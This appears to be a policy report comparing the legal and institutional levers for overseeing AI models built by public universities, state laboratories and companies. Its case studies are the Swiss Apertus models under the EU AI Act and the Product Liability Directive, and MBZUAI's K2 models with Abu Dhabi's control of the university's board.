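# Oversight of frontier AI built by state-linked universities, state laboratories and private firms

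## Who builds frontier AI, and what an oversight lever is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest current capability. Companies build most of them, but universities and government laboratories also train large models, and each kind of organisation answers to different people. A public university deals with a ministry, grant funders and a research ethics committee, while a startup deals with investors and customers. Whether these differences change what outsiders can do about safety depends on the model's institutional home, meaning the kind of organisation that builds it, and on the oversight levers available. An oversight lever is a power that someone outside the development team can use to demand, block or penalise something about a model.

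### Six kinds of builder

A state-linked university is one that a government founded, owns or mainly funds, or whose leaders a government appoints. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, are examples. They build the Apertus models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July 2026. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi is another, founded by a government specifically for AI. Its Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) dates from May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) released the institute's K2 Horizon, a set of six models.

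A state laboratory is a non-university research body that a government owns or mainly funds. One example is the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which makes the Intern models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, is a university spin-out that sells the GLM models. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded it to commercialise their work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began as a startup with no parent university or corporate group. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, belongs to the conglomerate Alphabet.

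Projects often span these categories. For example, MBZUAI, the technology group G42 and the chip company Cerebras Systems jointly announced K2 Think V2 in January 2026 (MBZUAI, 2026). This matters for oversight because a lever usually applies to a particular legal person. A condition in a university's grant binds the university, but it binds a corporate partner only if the terms include that partner.

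### How much of the frontier universities build

On current figures, universities build very few notable AI models on their own. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models for 2025 and attributes 87 of them (91.6%) to industry, one to academia alone, five to collaborations between industry and academia, and two to other builders. The research group Epoch AI labels models "notable" by hand, for state-of-the-art results, historical significance or many citations, so the count is neither a complete list of models nor a list of frontier models. It also understates how much universities contribute. Tsinghua is listed as a contributor to four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois to three, mostly through joint work. Z.ai, which has its origins at Tsinghua, is counted as a company.

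Capability scores support the same conclusion. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. Using a single version of the index, the firm's *Claude Opus 5 vs K2-V2* scores Anthropic's model at 63 and K2-V2, the base of K2 Think V2, at 14. Opus 5 is newer, which somewhat exaggerates the gap.

K2 Horizon is a fairer test, since its release came within days of a new leader. On 1 September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at the top of its index. The two models' results on three shared benchmarks are far apart:

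| Benchmark | K2 Horizon 375B | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work at a computer's command line) | 70.2% | 91.4% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7% | 62.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0% | 59.1% |

The left-hand column comes from the builder's model card, IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, and the right-hand one from Artificial Analysis. Differences in test set-up could account for a few points, but hardly for twenty. The overall index suggests a similar gap, though less exactly. Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model a score of 31, well above the median of 18 for open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) of its size. Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led version 4.3 of the index with 53. Artificial Analysis made the index harder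 several times that autumn (Fable 5.1 had scored 66 on an earlier version), so the 22-point difference is only a rough measure of the gap.

Even so, the model card advertises "frontier-class agentic performance". The only closed models it includes for comparison are GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It omits Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which led the index that week. MBZUAI had already called K2-V2 "fully frontier-class" in January. In such cases "frontier-class" is the builder's own label, and it is weak evidence of whether the model carries the risks that worry regulators. University-built models are useful for studying how oversight works on a public institution, but the most capable systems are built elsewhere. In early November, all fifteen models in the comparison table of Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI* came from companies, although Artificial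 Analysis chose which models to show.

### Training compute

Capability is hard to write into a law because it is known only after a model has been built and tested. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is easier to state in advance. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws, including New York's and California's, use training compute to define which models they cover.

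For a dense language model, one in which every parameter works on every piece of text, the usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token the model processes, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Training then runs backwards through the model to work out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more operations per parameter. *Apertus* (2026), the paper on the Swiss models, reports that the larger one has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimate leaves out abandoned runs and some operations whose number grows with the length of the text.

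The formula needs an adjustment for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion per token. The formula should use the 23 billion figure, because using all 375 billion would overstate the compute about sixteenfold.

Outsiders can try to estimate a model's training compute without the builder's help. According to Stanford HAI, Epoch AI estimates unreported compute by counting operations from a model's architecture and data, or from the hardware and how long it ran. Where neither method works, it infers compute from benchmark results. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can therefore check the Swiss model's compute with simple arithmetic, but they have to guess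 the compute of the models most likely to cross a legal threshold.

### Four questions about a lever

Four questions determine whether a form of oversight is a lever: who may use the power, what event triggers it, what its holder can demand, and what happens if the builder refuses. Much of what passes for oversight is not a lever, because it consists of promises or publications that nobody can enforce.

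The test closely resembles Mark Bovens' account of accountability in political science, which has three conditions. Someone must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to require a justification, and that body must be able to impose consequences. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses this account to assess six AI governance arrangements. It rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as strong on all three conditions in its regulation of medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer submits evidence before sale, the agency collects reports of harm afterwards, and it can order recalls or withdraw its authorisation. The ratings are one analyst's judgement, but the test's four questions all have clear answers for the FDA's powers, which is true of few powers over general-purpose models.

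Seven oversight levers matter most for builders of frontier AI. The entries below describe the usual form of each, but details vary with the statute or contract.

| Lever | Who may use it | Trigger | Possible demand | If the builder refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | Whoever gives money or computing time | An application, renewal or report | Safety tests, reports, limits on use | The funder withholds or reclaims support |
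| Ethics review | A research ethics committee | A research plan, typically one involving people | Changes, or that the study not begin | The institution bars the study, if the verdict binds |
| Liability | Injured parties or public authorities | Harm or a breach of duty | Compensation or a change of conduct | A court enforces its judgment |
| Disclosure duty | A regulator, investors or the public | A release, an incident or a share offering | Specified information | A fine or a lawsuit |
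| Ownership and appointments | Owners, or a government that names the leaders | A board vote or the end of a term | New leaders or a new policy | The owner dismisses the leaders |
| Supply of chips | Chip makers, cloud companies, export authorities | An order or a licence application | Assurances about users and uses | The builder gets no chips |
| Emergency order | A government with statutory powers | An urgent threat | A halt or a withdrawal | Legal penalties |

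These levers differ in when they apply as much as in who holds them. Funding conditions, ethics review and chip supply can all work before training starts, when a builder that is refused loses little more than a plan. Before release, a regulator may require tests or approval, and a builder under a disclosure duty may have to publish what it knows. Liability mostly works after harm, though the prospect of a lawsuit can make a builder careful earlier. An owner or a government with emergency powers can step in at any stage.

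The timing of oversight is decisive for open-weight models such as K2 Horizon and Apertus. A court can order the builder to stop distributing a model, but the order does not delete copies that people have already downloaded. A lever that works only after harm may therefore punish the builder without containing the model.

Chip supply has become a lever because few firms control it. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip and that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Universities and conglomerates depend on the same factories.

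Disclosure is the oversight lever most easily confused with something builders do voluntarily. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* awards up to 18 points for access to a model's weights, data, methods and code, and converts the total to a scale of 100. Apertus and K2 Think V2 share the top score of 89, while two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5 nano, score 6. Openness helps anyone who wants to inspect a model, but a high score does not show that anyone could have compelled the builder to disclose, or could stop it from withholding the next model's data. Closed release is the norm, and 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code.

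### Being able to check and being able to stop

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. It argues that in frontier AI different parties hold these, and no structure connects them. Companies build and decide. Independent evaluators can examine a model and warn about it. Governments can regulate, but only within their borders.

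The paper's main example is Anthropic's promise in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Anthropic compared this to bank supervision, and the paper lists what the comparison leaves out. A bank supervisor's pay does not depend on the bank's goodwill. The supervisor can escalate in known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and can ultimately act, for instance by freezing a product or blocking a dividend. An evaluator with a desk in the building and a right to publish has neither that independence nor those powers. The evaluator fails the last question of the four-question test, since nothing happens if the company carries on.

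Conversely, a court can have real power to limit the use of a system that it cannot check. In *State v. Loomis*, a case Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify how COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, reached its scores, because the method was a trade secret. The court still forbade judges to let the score determine a sentence. However, a court in this position may well restrict the wrong thing.

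Even a body with both abilities may not act. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had voiced concerns about it for years. FINMA never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. A list of a body's legal powers therefore overstates its oversight unless it has used them or would credibly do so. The paper relies largely on such analogies, and three of its authors work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends. Its distinction between checking and stopping holds despite that conflict of interest, but its forecast that safer companies will win more customers deserves more caution.

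### Three expectations

Public builders may be easier to hold to account than private ones. Taxpayers fund them, ministers or parliaments can question their leaders, and legislatures can attach requirements to their budgets. Universities also already have committees that examine research before it begins. If so, outsiders should be able to enforce more demands on a Swiss university than on a startup, and to do so earlier in a model's life. The openness scores are weak evidence for this because some private builders also score highly. Models from the Allen Institute for AI, a private non-profit, share the top score, and one from Nvidia reaches 83.

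The opposite expectation is that private builders are easier to hold to account, because the state is not supervising itself. A ministry that founded a university, chose its president and advertised its model as a national achievement has reasons not to stop the model's release. Secrecy can make this worse, and Rosenbacke and colleagues consider defence and intelligence systems the least likely to have a public record. But regulators are not always independent of private builders either. Governments buy from AI companies, tax them and sometimes invest in them, and the US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. States can also separate building from checking, as NASA does by having a team with its own managers and budget check the software on which astronauts' lives depend. The reasoning behind this expectation therefore applies wherever the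 same officials promote a builder and police it, whether the builder is public or private.

Whether a builder is a university, a state laboratory or a company may matter less than which law applies to it and who supplies its money and chips. The EU AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, which can be a company or a public body. A funder can attach the same safety condition to a university's grant and a company's subsidy, and an export authority can refuse chips to either. On this view, two builders under the same law and with the same suppliers should face much the same demands, whatever their legal form. It would be evidence against this view if a university escaped a duty that bound a comparable company, or the reverse.

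These expectations are hard to tell apart because the differences between builders are correlated. Universities tend to release smaller models with open weights, while the leading companies sell access to larger closed ones, so a difference in oversight could come from the type of builder, the model's size or how it is released. Similarly, the most capable systems in Rost's sample also have the weakest institutions around them, and six cases are too few to show which explains the poor ratings. China comes closest to holding the law constant, since its universities, state laboratories and firms work under one set of rules.

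## Apertus: a model built by Swiss public universities

Public bodies supplied the researchers, the computer and the main funding for Apertus, the Swiss family of open models. This makes Apertus a good test of whether public builders are easier to hold to account than private ones. The Swiss government, parliament and the universities' supervisory board all have some power over the institutions involved. But the bodies best placed to set a safety requirement also paid for the model or helped to build it.

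### Who built it and who paid

ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS, which ETH Zurich runs, announced the project in July 2025 and released two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 2 September. The project is part of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that the two universities lead. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich runs the project with Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL.

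According to the release announcement for *Apertus*, CSCS contributed more than 10 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip working for an hour) on its Alps supercomputer to Apertus and more specialised models. The ETH Board, which manages and supervises both universities, provided funding. Commercial partners also contributed, chiefly Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state.

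The main training run of the larger model took about 6 million GPU hours, on up to 4,096 chips at once. The technical report on *Apertus* describes training data of 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it non-English. The team used only openly available data. It left out websites that had opted out of AI crawling and removed them from older crawls as well. It trained with the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens to make long passages harder to memorize. To test this, the team inserted book passages into the training data up to 128 times. On average the model recalled them no better than passages it had never seen, though it reproduced some famous texts, such as the Bible, that appear across the web in slightly different versions.

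The team designed its data filters to comply with the EU AI Act's rules on training data, which mainly concern copyright and privacy. So a law did shape Apertus before training began, but it was the EU's rather than Switzerland's.

Version 1.5, released in July 2026, builds on the first models with extra training. The model card for the smaller version, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, gives this as 2 trillion tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model and 4 trillion for the 8-billion-parameter one. The new version also accepts images and sound. In EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5*, Schlag describes the project as "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", which fits the benchmark gap between university models and the leaders. The canton of Ticino nonetheless uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents. Ibrahim (2026), in *Swiss AI model Apertus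 one year on*, counted more than four million downloads but noted that weaknesses on key tasks still held the model back.

### The decision to release

The developers tested the first version for safety themselves. On HarmBench, a set of requests for help with things like weapons, cybercrime and harassment, the larger model scored 31.9, where a lower score is safer. OLMo 2 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, scored 22.5 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 38.8. Apertus scored 10.3 on plain requests and 36.2 when the testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals.

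The team did not try to make the model resistant to jailbreaks. It reasoned, fairly, that anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, so protection has to come from whoever runs the model in a product. The team filtered the training data instead, but the filters it lists removed personal data, toxic text and pages whose owners had opted out. None of them targeted knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

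Safety testing was also limited in the languages it covered. The multilingual safety benchmark included 12 languages, a tiny share of those in the training data, and the team acknowledges that it did not test every one. It added manual tests in less common languages on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, medical disinformation and propaganda. These tests found room for improvement but no issue "that would have warranted the delay of the model release".

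The developers made that judgement about their own model, and neither Swiss nor EU law required them to get anyone else's approval first. They may well have been right, because Apertus is far from the frontier. They also openly advised users to deploy it only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". But openness about a model does not guarantee how it behaves, and *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reported that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems.

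### What Swiss institutions could have required

The federal mandate is Switzerland's broadest means of oversight. Every four years the Federal Council, the country's government, sets strategic objectives for ETH Zurich, EPFL and four research institutes, and parliament approves a spending ceiling for them. Either body could insist on safety testing for publicly funded AI models. But the objectives cover six institutions and nearly every field of science, and the constitution protects freedom of research, so the mandate is better suited to setting a general rule than to deciding about one model.

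The ETH Board is closer to the project. It divides the federal money among the institutions and agrees targets with them, so it could make outside testing a condition of its support. But it is not very independent, because the presidents of ETH Zurich and EPFL sit on it and it helped pay for Apertus. The release announcement credits the board's funding but mentions no safety condition.

CSCS had the most direct means of oversight, because the team could not have trained the model without its chips. A supercomputing centre can require a safety plan before it grants computing time, and withdraw the grant if the team does not follow the plan. CSCS awarded Apertus its time under an ordinary project number, and the acknowledgement in the technical report does not mention a safety condition either. Refusing the time would have meant stopping its own project, because CSCS also helped build Apertus.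 Its engineers co-wrote the report, its director, Thomas Schulthess, is one of the project's advisers, and it released the model jointly with the universities.

Research ethics committees are more independent, but their remit fits language models badly. Swiss law requires a cantonal committee's approval for research on human diseases or the human body that involves people, their biological material or their health data. ETH Zurich and EPFL have their own committees for other studies with human participants. Training a model on public web pages involves no participants in the usual sense, even though the pages contain a lot of information about people. The team plans later studies with professionals and members of the public, which would fit a committee's remit much better. But the committee would be protecting the people in the study, and might never consider what others could do with the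 released weights.

Under freedom-of-information law, anyone can ask the two universities for official documents without giving a reason, because both belong to the decentralised federal administration. Outsiders have no such right against a private company. If a university refuses, the applicant can go to mediation before the federal data protection commissioner and eventually to court. For Apertus, requests would add little technical information, since the code, data recipes and test results are already public. They could add more about institutional matters, such as the terms of the computing grant or the minutes of a release decision. The law does not oblige a university to run new tests, and it allows exceptions, for example for business secrets.

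State liability applies only after someone has suffered harm. Under the Government Liability Act, an injured person must prove that an unlawful act in the performance of a public task caused the damage, but need not prove that any particular employee was at fault. For a body with its own legal personality, such as ETH Zurich, the claim goes to the institution, and the federal government covers whatever the institution cannot pay. A successful claimant is therefore more likely to be paid in full than one who sues a typical startup. Unlawfulness is difficult to prove because publishing a model breaks no obvious rule, and where the loss is purely financial, the claimant must identify a specific legal norm meant to protect against it.

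Bodies with a stake in the model hold the oversight powers that apply before training, when a refusal would be most effective. The public can only obtain documents through freedom of information requests or money through liability claims.

### How the EU AI Act treats a university

Switzerland has no counterpart to the EU AI Act. The Federal Council decided in February 2025 to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention and to adjust Swiss law mostly sector by sector. The EU's rules still apply to Apertus because they cover any provider that places a model on the EU market, regardless of where the provider is based.

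The Act's rules for providers apply to public bodies as well as private firms. Article 3 defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even when another company hosts the repository. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though it can be the consortium itself. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will use them in enforcement, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page.

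The Swiss AI Initiative appears as the provider of Apertus. It is a programme of two universities, so a regulator would probably have to fine ETH Zurich, EPFL or both. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 2 of the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. This exclusion stopped fitting Apertus on release, because the licence allows commercial use and Swisscom offered the model to its business customers the same day. A university that shared a model only with other researchers, for research only, would have a much better case. Article 2 also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions, and Apertus could rely on this exclusion while it was in training.

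A public university that gives a model away might also argue that it has not placed the model on the market, because the Act's definition requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". The definition includes free supply, which weakens this argument. The Swiss team has not relied on it, and has published the documents that the Act requires from a provider.

#### Two compute lines

The Act's requirements depend largely on training compute. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model that can generate language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, and protect the model against theft and attack. The provider may contest the presumption, and the Commission may also designate a model below this threshold as posing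 systemic risk.

The usual formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus, and the team's more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. Both figures are far above the lower threshold and about two-thirds of the upper one. The 8-billion-parameter model comes out at 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, which also makes it general-purpose.

Version 1.5 is closer to the upper line, because the Act counts cumulative compute and the guidelines treat continued training as part of the same model's life. With 17 trillion tokens in total, the larger model reaches about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A model of this size would cross 10²⁵ at

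10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 70 × 10⁹) ≈ 23.8 trillion tokens

by the formula, or at about 22.3 trillion if compute per token matches the team's estimate for the first version. Three or four more updates as large as the last one would therefore take Apertus over the line, even if it were still well behind the leading models. Until then, EU law does not oblige the universities to test Apertus for severe risks at all. The safety tests they ran were their own choice.

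#### The open-source exemption

Below the upper threshold, open-source providers are also exempt from some paperwork. They need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* states that every provider of a general-purpose model must publish this summary.

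To qualify for the exemption, a model's licence must let people use, change and share it freely, though the guidelines allow proportionate safety restrictions. The provider must also not monetise the model, and the guidelines count it as monetisation if users have to provide personal data for anything beyond what is strictly necessary for security. To download version 1.5, users must accept a usage policy and share their email address and username. The universities may use these details to verify users for security, but they could lose the exemption if they used the addresses for something else, such as publicity. Losing it would make little practical difference to a team that already publishes nearly everything.

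### The grades for training-data summaries

Outsiders have compared Apertus with other builders in detail on only one part of the Act, the training-data summary. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) turned the Commission's template into a checklist of 242 items in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, now runs a public website for the grading.

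Under the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, an assessor scores each item 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies that score by a weight for importance. The researchers chose the weights, which range from 1 to 25. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score. Accessibility and comprehension make up a separate usefulness score, which measures whether someone such as a copyright holder could act on the information. The calculation excludes items that do not apply to a model. A score of 90% earns an A, 80% a B+ and 50% a C. In the original study, one researcher graded each summary and another checked the result.

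By January 2026 the researchers had found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The duty already applied to new models, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. Apertus did best, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Its summary was also ready on time, as the lab's evaluation of *Apertus* gives the last update as 1 September 2025, the day before release. The summary's faults were minor, such as a vague description of the kinds of text and no list of the EU languages covered.

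Fines became possible on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported typical grades of C for transparency and C to D for usefulness. Most providers that used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, did not say which version they used, and none named the websites they had crawled. The increase from four summaries to 39 suggests that many companies waited to publish until they could be fined, although some of the increase reflects new models. In early December the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries and 46 models without one.

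Two public universities complied early and well, while much richer companies did not. Their being public institutions may explain this, but so may Apertus's unusual openness, since a team that has already published its data has little reason to be vague when summarizing it. Comparing other builders helps to separate the two explanations. The scores below are percentages from the AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* as of early December, after some regrading.

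| Model | Builder | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias, a company | 97 | 97 |
| Apertus | Swiss public universities | 90 | 97 |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public universities | 86 | 96 |
| PLLuM 12B | Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs | 86 | 68 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Hugging Face, a company | 81 | 85 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Vision 15B | Microsoft, a company | 63 | 39 |
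| Phi-4 | Microsoft, a company | 32 | 24 |

Two companies, Hugging Face and Microsoft, let people download the weights of SmolLM3 and Phi-4 respectively. Hugging Face also publishes SmolLM3's training data, and SmolLM3's summary scores 49 points higher for transparency than Phi-4's. SmolLM3 and the first Apertus are both fully open and are only 9 points apart, although they have different kinds of builder. A French company ranks first, while a government ministry scores no higher than Apertus 1.5 for transparency and much lower for usefulness. On this evidence, openness about data matters far more than whether the builder is a university. The European Open Source AI Index supports this conclusion, as it lists models from universities, a non-profit and a company side by side.

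Phi-4 is not an entirely fair comparison, however. Microsoft released it before August 2025, so its summary is not due until August 2027, and the file that the researchers graded was never labelled as the official summary. The newer Phi model, which scored 63%, is a better comparison, though it still leaves an 18-point gap between Microsoft and Hugging Face.

The scores also depend on where a builder gets its data. Apertus relied on existing public datasets, which are easy to list, and a builder that does no crawling of its own has fewer questions to answer. The summary for version 1.5, though, declared that the team had used crawlers and gave no details. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave it 54% for transparency, a C. By December the score was 86%, so one section can move a model from the middle of the field to near the top.

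The graders' goodwill may also have raised the grades somewhat. The Swiss team met the graders and promised to improve, and the AI Accountability Lab's *Updates from Providers!* (2026) calls the team's summary a role model. But the checklist is public, so anyone who doubts a score can repeat the grading.

Lack of capacity is a weak excuse for companies that don't publish good summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) point out in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that small teams of researchers produced good summaries without being overburdened. A large company does have more to lose from a detailed summary, since it faces lawsuits over its data and competitors who would like to copy it.

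Even a perfect training-data summary provides limited oversight. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but will not check whether particular works were in the training data. The summary mainly serves copyright and privacy purposes, so an A grade is not evidence that a model is safe.

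### Who pays if a free model does harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, though a court can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence and can presume some of these points in technically complex cases. The directive covers death and injury, as well as damage to property and loss of data, unless the property or data is used only for professional purposes.

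The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so they do not cover the versions of Apertus released so far. Later versions will come soon, because the team promises new weights at least twice a year. One reason for this schedule is that people can ask the team to delete their personal data, which it does by updating its filters and retraining. In the model card, the team urges users to download fresh weights every six months, but nobody can make them do so.

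Later versions may fall outside the directive anyway. Article 2 excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity. The recitals, which explain how to read the law, add that putting software on an open repository does not by itself make the supply commercial, and that supply by a non-profit organisation is normally not commercial. A university that gives its model away seems to be the kind of developer the exclusion was meant for.

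It is less certain how far this protects a university with business partners. Under the recitals, software is commercial if the supplier charges for it, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than security, compatibility or interoperability. The email addresses collected for version 1.5 could therefore matter too. The AI Act uses the same phrase about commercial activity to decide whether a model is on the market at all. Unless courts give the phrase a different meaning in each law, it is hard for universities to reconcile accepting a provider's duties under the AI Act with claiming to be non-commercial under the other law.

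If the exclusion holds, an injured person's claim depends on how the model reached them. In September 2026 the Swiss technology company Proton began to offer Apertus 1.5 in its assistant Lumo (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*). A company that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software as if they were its own. Someone in the EU injured by a future version of such a product could therefore claim against the company without having to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the product around it. The universities would not be liable under the directive.

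Someone harmed by a copy that a private individual downloaded and ran has no such company to turn to. They could sue the individual under ordinary national law, which usually means proving fault, or try to claim against the universities under the Swiss Government Liability Act. The universities have tried to pass the cost of claims against them on to users. A post on the Open Source Initiative's forum about *Apertus* quotes the first version's usage policy, in which users agree to "indemnify, defend, and hold harmless" ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from their use. The clause does not bind the injured person, who never agreed to it, and it helps the universities only if they can find the user and the user can pay.

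## K2 Think: a state-founded university and its corporate partners

Like the Swiss universities, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a public body that gives its models away, but Abu Dhabi's government controls it much more tightly than the Swiss government controls ETH Zurich. A small group of officials and executives appoints its trustees, approves its budget and runs the company that helped launch K2 Think, its best-known model. They could probably stop a release within a day, but most of them have a stake in the models' success.

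### From K2 Think to K2 Horizon

MBZUAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, launched the first K2 Think in September 2025 (MBZUAI, 2025). The university's Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) built the 32-billion-parameter system from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The team trained Qwen on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *K2-Think* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model matched or beat much larger open models, such as DeepSeek V3.1, in mathematics.

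The corporate partners did less to build K2 Think than the joint announcements might suggest. According to The National's *UAE's MBZUAI launches K2 Think, a smaller AI system*, G42 supported the infrastructure and was to look for commercial uses. Cerebras Systems, a US chip company, supplied the hardware that runs the finished model.

MBZUAI described this first version as fully open source, including its training data, but that was true only of the training IFM had done itself. Alibaba had not published Qwen's data, so outsiders could not inspect the training that gave the model most of its knowledge. MBZUAI more or less conceded this in January 2026, when it called K2 Think V2 "the first to be open from end-to-end".

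V2 has 70 billion parameters and uses IFM's own base model, K2-V2, instead of Qwen. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the model "fully sovereign" because IFM selected all the data, although some of the science questions came from Nemotron, a dataset by the US company Nvidia.

V2 was good at competition mathematics, scoring 90.4% on the AIME 2025 problems, but was well behind the leading models elsewhere. IFM gives its scores as 33.0% on SciCode and 9.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, about half and one-sixth, respectively, of what Claude Fable 5.1 later scored. K2 Horizon, which MBZUAI announced in September 2026 without G42, quickly narrowed the gap. Its largest model more than tripled V2's score on Humanity's Last Exam. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026) noted that the model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index then in use, 30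 points more than its predecessor. At that pace, a safety judgement about one release is of little use in assessing the next.

### Who can instruct the university

MBZUAI's founding law, published in the Abu Dhabi Government's *Official Gazette* (2019), gives the university its own legal personality but affiliates it to the Executive Council, the emirate's government. The council's chairman appoints the trustees for renewable three-year terms and appoints the university's president on their recommendation. The trustees approve research policy and partnerships, and send the annual budget to the Executive Council for approval. Much of the university's money comes from the Abu Dhabi government.

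Companies can also pay for particular research projects outside the approved budget. A corporate partner, like the government, could therefore attach a safety condition to its funding.

MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025) reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan named the new board in February 2025 under directives from the ruler, Sheikh Mohamed. Sheikh Tahnoon is Abu Dhabi's deputy ruler and the UAE's national security adviser. He made the appointments as chairman of the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which oversees AI policy in the emirate. The 2019 procedure gave that power to a different office. Unless a later law moved it, the ruler's wishes seem to count for more than the procedure.

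Most of the new trustees also held posts connected with AI or the government. The table draws on Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. MGX, which appears there several times, is Abu Dhabi's AI investment company.

| Trustee | Other posts at the time of appointment |
|---|---|
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak (chair) | Chief executive of the state investment fund Mubadala, vice-chairman of MGX, board member of G42, member of the AI council |
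| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42, board member of MGX, member of the AI council |
| Martin Edelman | General counsel of G42, board member of MGX |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chair of the Department of Finance, board member of MGX, member of the AI council |
| Saif Ghobash | Secretary-general of the Executive Council |
| Rima Al Muhairi | Senior official in the Executive Affairs Authority |
| Eric Xing | President of MBZUAI and later founder of IFM |
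| Lisa Su | Chief executive of the US chip company AMD |
| Daniela Rus | Director of the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology |

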